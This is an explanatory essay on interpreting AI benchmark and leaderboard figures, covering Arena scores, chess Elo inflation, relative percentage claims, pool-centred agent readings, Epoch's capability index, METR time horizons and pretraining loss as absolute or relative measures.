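If a developer tests 50 identical copies of a model and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 11 points too high on average, by luck alone. Arena also estimates about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the effect disappears as new votes come in. Since September 2025, it has marked the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until they have enough votes from after their release.

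Singh and colleagues give much larger but inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objects that these figures come from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues chose how much the versions differ, and that the results depend on this choice. The objection is fair, but real versions do differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of an image-reading model, Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1097 and 1059. The margins of error overlap slightly, so even this difference could be partly luck. Two identical copies of a smaller model scored 1069 and 1052, a difference well within the margins of error.

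Much of the disagreement comes from estimating different things. Arena's 11 points are an error in the score that fresh votes will remove. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, voters really do like some versions more than others, and most of the winner's higher score reflects that preference. Arena thinks it is good to help developers find the version people prefer, though that version may not be better at anything else.

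Singh and colleagues studied a similar question by training a small language model on different amounts of Arena data. They compared its answers with those of a frozen model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 fixed prompts from Arena, using a fixed version of GPT-4o as the judge. When trained without Arena data, their model won 23.5% of the comparisons. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, it won 49.9%, a gain equivalent to about 204 rating points. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

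The opponent, prompts and judge stayed the same, so the first result is an absolute improvement in the model's win rate against Llama on those prompts. The MMLU result suggests that the improvement did not extend to academic knowledge. Arena points out that the test used an AI judge instead of human voters, so it does not show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard.

### Chess, where no player is frozen

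Chess organisations have used Elo ratings for more than fifty years without an equivalent of a frozen model. Players improve, age and retire, so today's grandmasters can't play the Anatoly Karpov of 1981. Karpov led the world rankings that year with a rating of 2695. About thirty years later, 45 players were rated 2700 or higher, and many chess fans concluded that ratings had inflated.

Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, distinguish two meanings of inflation. If a rating of 2700 is supposed to mean being among the very best players in the world, ratings have clearly inflated. If it is supposed to mean a certain level of skill, game results cannot show whether ratings have inflated, because they do not fix the overall level of the ratings, just as votes do not fix the overall level of arena scores.

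Although the players change, the records of their moves do not. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used a chess program, Rybka 3, to evaluate the moves in games from three periods. They grouped the games by rating, taking only those in which both players were close to the same level. The results for players rated about 2500 were:

| Period | Moves that matched the program's first choice | Average loss per move, in pawns |
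|---|---|---|
| 1976–1979 | 52.5% | 0.068 |
| 1991–1994 | 53.8% | 0.069 |
| 2006–2009 | 53.1% | 0.071 |

The loss is the program's evaluation of the best move minus its evaluation of the move played, adjusted because people make larger errors when one side is well ahead. Regan and Haworth also fitted a model of how players choose moves. One parameter measures how well a player can tell good moves from slightly worse ones, and another measures how consistently the player avoids bad ones. They found little or no rating inflation, and perhaps some deflation.

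In the later analysis, Regan and colleagues converted move quality into ratings, using a conversion based only on games from 2006 to 2009. By this measure, players rated 2500 or 2600 in the late 1970s were slightly stronger than modern players with the same rating, while those rated 2300 or 2400 were slightly weaker. All the differences were less than about 50 points. If the program is a fair judge, this limits how far the meaning of a rating could have shifted, which game results alone could not do.

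Rybka is an imperfect judge. Regan and Haworth estimate that, at the setting they used, it played at about 2650 to 2700, no higher than the best players whose moves it evaluated. Regan and colleagues admit that their model may favour quiet, strategic players over those who set their opponents difficult problems. The model's ratings for single events are also erratic, with 2936 for José Raúl Capablanca at a tournament in 1927 and only 2481 for Garry Kasparov at one in 1994. In *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, Haworth, Biswas and Regan list the apparent absence of inflation among the surprising findings that need further investigation.

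Ratings have since become less reliable, especially for weaker players. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, Sonas (2024) examined five years of games for FIDE, the International Chess Federation. Players with a 200-point advantage should have scored 76% but scored only 68%. Among players rated between 1000 and 2000, real differences in strength were only about 60% as large as the published rating differences.

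This error in the unit shows up in game results, which Elo ratings are supposed to predict, but a fall in the general level of ratings does not. Sonas infers that ratings have also deflated, partly from the number of players rated 2200 or more, which had stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 since 2010 while many thousands of young players joined the lists. He attributes the deflation to newcomers whose first ratings are too low. They take points from established players, who become underrated and take points from others.

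On 1 March 2024, FIDE gave every player rated between 1000 and 2000 a one-time rating increase (*New rating regulations come into force*, 2024). According to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300,000 players*, the increase was 40% of the distance to 2000, so a player rated 1500 moved up to 1700 without getting better at chess. Otto Milvang, a Norwegian chess official, objected that this would not fix rating deflation.

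Regan used computer analysis to check Sonas's diagnosis. He told Krunic (2024), in *Will it become fair enough?*, that the relationship between ratings and move quality bends at almost exactly 2000, where Sonas had proposed to stop the correction. Regan suspects that the ratings of the world's top players have deflated by 25 to 50 points, but he has not been able to confirm this from their moves, partly because the ratings themselves are uncertain by almost that much.

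## Gains reported as percentages or against a pool average

Chess results and arena votes record only who did better, so nobody can work out the general level of play or of answers from them alone. Other AI results are relative only because of how they are reported. A developer who announces that errors fell by half without giving the error rates has normally measured both, and a platform that publishes only how far each model is above average has the data to calculate that average.

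### "Errors fell by half"

The absolute quantity at issue here is how many percentage points a model's error rate fell on a stated set of tasks. If the rate started at *e* and fell by a fraction *r*, it fell by *r* × *e* points. For a fall by half, that is half the starting rate:

| Starting error rate | New error rate | Fall in points | Errors avoided per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 40 | 4,000 |
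| 4% | 2% | 2 | 200 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1 |

An error rate can't be higher than 100%, so halving it lowers it by at most 50 percentage points. The fall must also be more than zero, because there has to be something to halve. A reader can't narrow that range without more information, but does know the direction of the change, which can't be determined for a bacterium's amount from its share alone.

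If the starting rate was between 1% and 4%, the fall was between 0.5 and 2 points. The largest possible fall is four times the smallest because the highest possible starting rate is four times the lowest. A reader can't narrow this range without learning more about the starting rate, however precisely the developer measured the percentage fall.

Percentage increases limit the absolute change more tightly. Arena (2026) reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer those responses. If people prefer a model's responses 20% of the time, the model prefers them 34% of the time, a difference of 14 points. If people prefer them 50% of the time, the model prefers them 85% of the time, a difference of 35 points. People can't prefer them more than about 59% of the time, because 1.7 times any higher rate would exceed 100%, so the difference is at most 41 points.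 The larger the reported increase, the lower the highest possible starting rate. For example, a success rate that grew tenfold started at 10% or less.

### Success or error as the base

If a model's success rate rises from 98% to 99%, its developer can say that errors fell by half or that successes rose by about 1%. If the rate rises from 1% to 2%, the developer can say that successes doubled or that errors fell by about 1%. Both models gained one percentage point, and either developer can accurately describe that gain as large or small by choosing whether to report successes or errors.

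Saying that errors halved is sometimes more useful than saying that successes rose by 1%. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, one failed step ruins it, and failures at different steps are unrelated. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37%. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete with the same chance of success. But for someone who uses a model for 1,000 separate tasks a year, halving the error rate from 0.02% to 0.01% prevents only about one error every ten years.

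Publishing the rates before and after a change avoids the problem. In November 2026, Arena announced a method called Interaction-as-a-Judge, in which AI agents evaluate applications by using them. Arena reported that the method improved results from 55.4% to 75.5% when a system spends extra computation on producing an answer. If these are success rates, the success rate rose by 20.1 percentage points (a 36% increase), the error rate fell by 45% (from 44.6% to 24.5%), and the odds of success became about 2.5 times as high.

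The two percentages would have been enough even if Arena had left out the rates. Let *s* be the starting success rate, *g* the fraction by which successes rose and *d* the fraction by which errors fell. Every point that successes gain is a point that errors lose, so

*g* × *s* = *d* × (1 − *s*), which gives *s* = *d* / (*g* + *d*)

With *g* = 0.36 and *d* = 0.45, the starting rate is 56% and the gain is 20 points, which matches the published figures apart from rounding. Two relative measurements determine the absolute change here because successes and errors add up to 100%, whereas the gut bacteria had no known total.

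The dollar value of an advertised percentage saving also depends on the base. In October 2026, Arena (2026) released a new version of Max, a program that routes requests to different AI models, and advertised "37% cost savings compared to top models". On a leaderboard Arena published that month, the median cost per task was $6.17 for Claude Opus 5.5 (Max), $4.12 for GPT-6 Astra (Max) and $0.75 for GPT-6.1 Sol (Max). A 37% saving would be $2.28 per task compared with Claude Opus 5.5, $1.52 compared with GPT-6 Astra and $0.28 compared with GPT-6.1 Sol.

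Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) recommends Gemini 4 Carbon (High) for near-frontier performance at a tenth of the price, and GPT-6.1 Terra (Medium) for solid performance at a hundredth. Their median costs per task are $2.17 and $0.22, about a fifteenth and a 150th of the $33.11 for the top-ranked Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), so both claims understate the savings relative to that model. But Carbon costs a quarter as much as the second-ranked model, Claude Opus 5.5 (Max), so "a tenth" depends on using the most expensive model as the base. The claims also make the two steps sound equal, although moving from Fable to Carbon saves about $31 per task and moving from Carbon to Terra saves only about $2 more.

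### How Agent Arena measures "net improvement"

In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard that doesn't use votes between pairs of answers. A user gives an AI agent a whole job, such as building a website, and Arena picks a model at random to plan the work and operate the tools. The absolute quantities are how often a given model succeeds at such jobs and how much that rate changes.

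In the post that introduced the method, Arena (2026) defines a model's score as the expected outcome with that model minus the expected outcome under a baseline. The baseline is typically uniform, which means that every model in the pool counts equally, however many sessions each one handled. If μ₁, …, μₙ are the average outcomes of the *n* models, then

net improvement of model *i* = μᵢ − (μ₁ + … + μₙ)/*n*

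Arena calculates this separately for several signals, such as whether the user finally approved the work, and averages the results. It gives recent sessions more weight so the scores reflect how agents perform now.

Random assignment makes the differences between models much more credible because each model gets a similar mix of jobs. If users chose their own models, they might save the hardest jobs for the best ones, which would then seem less reliable than they are. However, Arena (2026) says in its guide to Agent Mode that it may switch to another model mid-session if a response is likely to fail. If it replaces weak models more often, their scores could be too high or too low, depending on which model Arena credits with the result.

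The guide, updated on 18 November 2026, lists four equally weighted signals:

- Task Completion, based on the user's final approval or disapproval of a task
- Praise vs Complaint, based on whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints
- Steerability, based on how well the model responds to the user's corrections
- Bash Reliability, based on errors the model makes when it types commands into a computer

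The original version also had a signal for calling tools that don't exist. In the current version, Arena still compares every model with the average model.

### Readings that move when the model does not

Suppose three models succeed at 50%, 60% and 70% of their tasks. The pool average is 60%, so they read −10, 0 and +10. Then a fourth model joins, with a success rate of 80%, and the average rises to 65%:

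| Model | Success rate | Reading among three | Reading among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | −10 | −15 |
| B | 60% | 0 | −5 |
| C | 70% | +10 | +5 |
| D | 80% | – | +15 |

C has lost half its lead over the average, although it performs exactly as well as before. Even if C had improved to 74% when D arrived, its reading would have fallen to +8. If all four models then gained ten points, no reading would change, because the readings always sum to zero, as centred log-ratios do.

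Arena's guide warns about the effect of newcomers and compares it to chess becoming harder when a stronger competitor enters. A single newcomer has less effect in a large pool. A newcomer that is 20 points better than the average of 49 models lowers the others' readings by only 0.4 points. But newcomers arrive often and tend to be better than the models already there.

The gap between two models on the same leaderboard doesn't depend on the pool. C beats B by ten points in both columns because, within each column, Arena subtracts the same average from both models' scores. That gap is an absolute difference between two systems, measured on similar jobs over the same period, and random assignment makes it a good estimate.

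Scores measured against a pool average can mislead when compared across dates. When Arena launched the leaderboard with 18 models, GPT 5.5 (High) led with +10.7%. By 13 August, the pool had grown to 49 models and Claude Opus 5 (High) led with +12.19% (Arena, 2026). GPT 5.5 (High) was still on the leaderboard, at +7.73%, so the new leader was 4.5 points ahead of the old one. That is three times the 1.5-point gain suggested by comparing each leader's score from its own date.

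It would be natural to blame the growing pool for the whole fall in GPT 5.5 (High)'s reading, but other readings fell by less:

| Model | June | 13 August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 (High) | +10.7 | +7.73 | −3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +8.1 | +6.89 | −1.2 |
| GPT 5.5 | +7.5 | +6.35 | −1.2 |

A rise in the pool average lowers every reading by the same amount, so it can't explain why the first fell by 1.8 points more than the third. As with the two species in the gut, at least one of these two models' own results must have changed by at least 0.9 points, leaving sampling error aside. For example, users may have brought different kinds of jobs, and GPT 5.5 (High) may have handled them less well.

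Comparisons that extend into the autumn are even harder because Arena changed two of its calculations. On 30 September it changed how it calculates Steerability, and on 12 October it changed the bash signal. Both changes involved the denominator of a rate. The top reading in October, +20.35% for Claude Opus 5.5 (Max), appears much higher than August's, but it came after these changes.

The old Steerability score covered only the turns in which a user had corrected the model. Suppose users correct model A in five of 100 turns and it fixes three of those mistakes, while they correct model B in 20 and it fixes 14. A would score 60% and B 70%, although B made far more mistakes. The new score covers every turn that Arena can judge, so A gets credit for the 95 turns that needed no correction. Arena says the best new models need fewer corrections, which the old score didn't measure. The old bash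 score excluded sessions without errors, while the new one counts failures per command. Some of the rise since August may come from these new definitions.

### What a floor and a ceiling add

Like the two chatbots' scores out of 100, success rates have a floor and a ceiling, so the readings contain more information about the level than arena scores do. If three models read −10, 0 and +10, the pool average must be at least 10%, or the worst model would succeed less than 0% of the time. It must be at most 90%, or the best would succeed more than 100% of the time. In general,

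−(lowest reading) ≤ pool average ≤ 100 − (highest reading)

These bounds can't be narrowed if the readings are all we know, and they are very wide for a pool of similar models. The best of the three could have a success rate anywhere from 20% to 100%, so if the readings were the same a year later, its rate could have risen or fallen by as much as 80 percentage points.

As with the two chatbots, a wider gap between the best and worst models gives a narrower range for the average. The width of the range is always 100 minus that gap, so readings of −50 and +40 would place the average between 50% and 60%.

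The June readings would put the pool average between 25.1% and 89.3%, mostly because of Grok 4.3's poor result. These bounds hold only if every signal is a rate between 0% and 100%, but one of the original five, the old bash signal, was a count. It measured how many further commands a model needed to recover from an error, with an extra penalty for giving up. This count has no natural upper limit, so averaging it with rates weakens any bound on the combined score. Readers could calculate safer bounds separately for each signal that is a rate.

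An evaluator could find the pool's average exactly by adding a dummy program that always fails, which fixes its success rate at the floor of 0%. If the other three programs succeed 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the average of all four is 45%, so the dummy would be reported as −45 and the others as +5, +15 and +25. Readers who know the dummy's true rate is 0% could work out that the average is 45%, then add 45 to each of the other figures to recover the success rates.

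The bounds also help clarify what the percent sign means. A reading of +10.7% means the model is 10.7 percentage points above the pool average, not that it succeeds 10.7% more often. If the readings were success rates, a model at +10.7% would succeed about 21% more often than the average model if the pool average were 50%, and about 13% more often if it were 80%.

### One number per signal

Arena doesn't need a dummy program, because it records the outcome of each session. It estimates how well each model does, then subtracts the pool average. If Arena published the pool average for each signal, four numbers in the current version, anyone could add them back to recover the original estimates. This would not work for Arena's vote-based scores.

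Publishing raw rates alongside the readings would take nothing away from people who only want to choose an agent. There is still a reasonable case for publishing only the readings, since these people mostly want to know which agent works best, and the gaps between models show that. Raw rates could also mislead people who compare them with success rates from other tests, because they depend on what Arena's users ask for and how readily those users press the approval button. That risk is a reason to publish the raw rates with an explanation.

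The format has since become harder to interpret. The coding leaderboard of 22 November shows index points instead of signed percentages, with Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) at 1,487 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) at 1,380. According to Arena's guide, the index comes from outcomes in separate sessions, not from votes between two models. The 107-point lead therefore doesn't necessarily mean a 65% win rate, as it would under the usual formula for arena scores. Without knowing how outcomes are converted to points, a reader can't tell how many percentage points of success the lead represents, or where the average model stands.

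Raw rates would show what share of the work users approved, but not whether the agents had become more capable. If Task Completion rose from 60% in June to 70% in December, the jobs might have become easier, or users' standards might have changed, as those of Arena's voters did in 2023 and 2024. Arena could estimate how much of the rise came from such changes by continuing to assign some sessions to a frozen model.

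## Fixed tasks, human baselines and combined indices

An evaluator can give every model the same tasks so that the tasks don't get easier, and can compare every answer with the same piece of human work to guard against changing standards. The success rate on such a test can show absolute change, but only on those tasks. Extending the result to AI capability in general requires further assumptions.

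### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed, such as product designs, games and architectural drawings. Each includes a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished version. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which most evaluators judge that the agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and that a reasonable client would accept it.

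In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, a rise of 38.8 percentage points in thirteen months. Since both rates are public, readers can also calculate that successes became 16.5 times as common and failures 40% less common.

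The projects and the professionals' work stayed the same between those dates, but the evaluators' standards may have changed. People who see better AI work every month may become harder to satisfy, as Arena's voters did. The professional's version gives evaluators a fixed example of acceptable work, which should limit this drift. Having today's evaluators regrade some of the work from 2025 would be a stricter check. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, but agreement is easy when almost everything fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

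An agent with a rate of 100% might still be worse than people at other remote work. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a freelancing website, and exclude tutoring, project management and anything else that requires talking to a client or working in a team. The rate also gives a cheap project the same weight as an expensive one. Manus completed projects worth $1,720 out of $143,991, so its share of the money (1.2%) was half its share of the projects.

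The rates were so close to zero that the agents were hard to tell apart. The six agents in the main results completed between about two and six projects each, so a single lucky success could change their order. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked evaluators which of two agents had come closer to satisfying a brief, and turned the answers into Elo scores. Unlike arena scores, these have a fixed level, because the human baseline is set at 1,000. This was possible because the automation rate already compares agents with professionals, as the share of projects on which an agent beats or ties with the professional. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411. If every agent improved by the same amount, all their scores would move closer to 1,000, whereas arena scores would not change.

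The anchored scores are still a poor substitute for the automation rate. Under the usual formula, Manus's deficit of 491 points implies that it should beat the professional about 5.6% of the time, more than twice the 2.5% that evaluators found. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the formula gives 3.3%, but evaluators found 0.8%. Comparing two unfinished pieces of work shows which agent is ahead, but doesn't accurately show how often its work is good enough to use.

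### Why a perfect score is a lower bound

A fixed test eventually becomes too easy for new models. Suppose a model passes all 100 tasks in a random sample from a large pool. If its true success rate were below 97%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, so we know its success rate on such tasks quite precisely. But the score shows only that its ability is high enough to pass these tasks. The identified set for its ability has no upper bound, so two models with perfect scores could be equally able or far apart.

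If a model's score on a fixed test rises from 60% to 100%, we can put a lower limit on its improvement but no upper limit. If its successor also scores 100%, the test gives no evidence about whether the successor is better. A score of zero puts an upper limit on ability but no lower one.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. To measure progress over a longer period, an evaluator has to connect tests of different difficulty.

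### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on 41 benchmarks. The method comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for school exams in which pupils answer different questions. As Epoch AI explains in its account of the method, it estimates a capability *C* for every model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* for every benchmark, using one equation:

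expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a benchmark as the opponent and a slope added. A model scores 50% on average when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have different slopes. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

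Two models can be compared without having taken the same test. Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 0.1, and an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. By the equation, the old model is 10 points above the easy benchmark and 10 points below the hard one, so the benchmarks are 20 points apart. If a new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, it is 10 points above that benchmark and 20 points above the old model. The new model doesn't have to take the easy benchmark, where the equation predicts it would score 95%.

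An improvement shared by all models would show up in the index but not in arena scores, because a benchmark's questions and answers stay fixed. If every new model were better by the same amount, they would all score higher on the same benchmarks, and the index's estimates of their capabilities would rise.

The index's zero and unit are still conventions. Its predictions stay the same if we add 50 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* reports that GPT-5 scored 2.7 in an earlier version. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

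The current version is a Bayesian model, which Epoch adopted to get better estimates of uncertainty (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Epoch defines the values of the two anchor models, so they have no uncertainty. Every other model's 90% interval describes its position relative to them.

### What the curve assumes

ECI resembles an interval scale in that ratios of gaps between scores don't depend on the zero or the unit. But those ratios do depend on the S-shaped logistic curve in Epoch's equation. On that curve, the step from 50% to 73% on a benchmark represents about the same gain in capability as the step from 95% to 98%. On the similar S-shaped curve of the normal distribution, the second step is only about 70% as large as the first. The same scores could therefore show steady progress on the logistic curve and slowing progress on the normal one.

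The choice of curve matters less with many benchmarks, since a model near the top of one test is usually in the middle of another. Epoch includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, where the choice makes the least difference. The y-axis essay is sceptical of the index but accepts that another standard curve would leave the broad picture much the same and mostly change the sizes of the gaps between particular models.

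Epoch makes a stronger assumption, that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, only shifted and stretched. Statisticians can instead assume only that better models score higher. In terms of partial identification, the data then identify the order of the models but nothing about the distances between them.

The index most directly measures how well a model should score on benchmarks like those in the collection, though Epoch describes it as a "general capability" scale. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

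### Task length in human time

METR's time horizon has a unit that Epoch's index lacks, the minute. METR pays professionals to attempt each of its tasks, most of which involve software, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. In the original version, the curve is

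log-odds of success = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

where *t* is the human time in minutes, and METR estimates *α* and *β* separately for each agent. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the log-odds are zero. With *α* = 6 and *β* = 1, the horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. That agent should succeed at 88% of tasks that take people 16 minutes and 12% of tasks that take them 256 minutes.

Zero minutes is a true zero, so one horizon can be twice as long as another. The minutes measure how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

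The length of a horizon in minutes depends on whom METR timed. Its professionals have about five years of relevant experience, but they don't know the project each task comes from. The y-axis essay notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than such outsiders on tasks taken from METR's code. If METR had timed people twice as fast at everything, every horizon would be half as long.

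The ratio between two horizons would not change, and neither would their doubling time. This is the same cancellation that makes the ratio of two species independent of the total. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this cancellation limits the effect of errors on METR's results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between the people METR timed would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The cancellation works only if the error is the same for all tasks. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

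The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. METR later re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the models on a larger set of tasks. METR (2026) reports that the new values generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals, so the choice of tasks did not determine the results at that range.

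Longer horizons are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the agents had nearly saturated the tasks, that few of the tasks were very long, and that METR more often had to guess how long those would take people. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Although human time has no upper limit as a scale, METR's tasks have a maximum length, so a horizon near that maximum is close to being only a lower bound.

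METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A time horizon measured on software tasks therefore can't be generalised to all intellectual work, and METR has never claimed that it can.

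### A straight line or an exponential

AI progress looks like a fairly straight line on a graph of the Epoch index and like an exponential on a graph of time horizons. In the y-axis essay, Lewis (2026) argues that the two graphs show essentially the same trend on different scales.

Each rise of about six points in the percentage of METR's tasks that a model solves goes with one doubling of its horizon. If a model that solves 50% of the tasks has a horizon of one hour, models that solve 56%, 62% and 68% would have horizons of about two, four and eight hours. If these models appeared six months apart, their percentages would form a straight line over time and their horizons an exponential curve, although both describe the same results on the same tasks.

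Lewis suggests that horizons grow exponentially because of how long tasks take people, not because AI improves exponentially. The time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task becomes more difficult for them. Someone who knows the multiplication table can recall a product in a second, but might need weeks with a textbook before solving a problem from a doctoral exam. If so, steady improvement in AI would produce exponential growth in horizons.

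Lewis also points out that if hours measured capability in equal steps, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes, a gain of 426 minutes.

This is a good reason not to treat hours as units of capability, but it is not an objection to measuring horizons in hours. Any quantity that more than doubles in one step, such as a bank balance, gains more in that step than in all its earlier history. METR's stated position is mostly about the hours. It says that an exponential fits the growth of horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line does, and that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Lewis's argument refutes neither statement, but it does undermine the conclusion, drawn from METR's graph, that AI capability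 in general is growing exponentially.

Epoch AI's position is more open to challenge. At launch, Epoch hoped the index would reveal changes in the pace of progress, and according to Lewis it describes the index as linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is. Nobody has a separate measure of capability to check this against. It is possible to test the more modest claim that ten more points on the index always add the same amount to the log-odds of success on a given benchmark. An index that passed this test would be an interval scale for success on benchmarks, though perhaps not for anything else.

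Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, ran a similar test on METR's data, with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship instead. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted results on unseen tasks better than one with METR's assumption. They dispute only that equal multiples represent equal progress, not that horizons have grown exponentially.

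### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Claims about acceleration depend on how the scale spaces its units. The best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, and METR's time horizons also began to grow faster. A finding is usually more credible when two measures agree.

Lewis suspects that the measures share a flaw. Developers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning around that time, and Lewis calculates that these separate similar models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older benchmarks do. The equation corrects for differences in slope only if its assumptions about the curves hold. METR similarly combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend bends close to where models pass from one set to the other. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive.

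*nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that the 2024 speed-up appears only in OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's ECI scores show a similar change of slope in late 2025. This counts against the idea that a stretch in the scale alone produced the speed-up. The two companies' models were at similar levels in 2024, so a stretch should have bent both lines at about the same time. The benchmarks could still have exaggerated OpenAI's gains if they shifted towards reasoning just as OpenAI began to train for it. Correcting the scale's spacing would not fix that, because the fault would lie in what the index covers.

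### Conclusions that survive a stretched ruler

Education researchers have the same difficulty when they ask whether one group of children is falling behind another. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, rescaled American children's reading scores without changing the children's rank order. Plausible rescalings reversed the apparent growth of the Black-white gap in the early school years in one survey and greatly reduced that growth in another.

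Likewise, whether AI companies appear to converge or diverge can depend on the scale. Suppose company X's best model has a horizon of two hours and company Y's has one hour, and a year later X's has eight hours and Y's has five. Y has fallen further behind in hours, since the gap grew from one to three, but is catching up on a logarithmic scale, since X's lead shrank from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.6.

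Rescaling can even change which company leads on average, although the ranking of individual models stays the same. If company X has two models with horizons of one hour and nine hours, and company Y has two with horizons of four hours each, X has the higher average, at five hours to Y's four. On a logarithmic scale Y leads, because X's average corresponds to three hours and Y's to four.

Other conclusions hold on any scale that keeps models in the same order. We can still say that a model has passed a certain level, or that every model a company released this year beats every model it released last year. We can also say how long a company took to reach a level its rival had already reached. An eight-month delay is the same whether we plot hours, logarithms or index points, because it is measured in calendar time.

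METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) applied the same principle in a small experiment. METR gave people eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to help. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That figure would be the same whether METR recorded the program's improvement in seconds or in per cent. But it describes a single task and compares only the two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saved compared with working without AI.

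### Loss on fixed text

Loss measures how well a model predicts a fixed text, and requires neither human graders nor human timings. Like a success rate on fixed tasks, it is an absolute quantity. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models, back to GPT-3.5, on its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR calculated from these figures, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

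This acceleration is hard to explain as an artifact of the scale. To remove it, a new scale would have to shrink the recent steps about sevenfold compared with the earlier ones. Perplexity, a common alternative equal to the exponential of loss, could shrink the steps after GPT-4o by a factor of about 2.5 at most, because GPT-4o's loss was only about 0.9 and loss can't fall below zero. OpenAI's models really have been getting better at predicting that code at a much faster rate, but this doesn't show that they have become more capable at the same rate.

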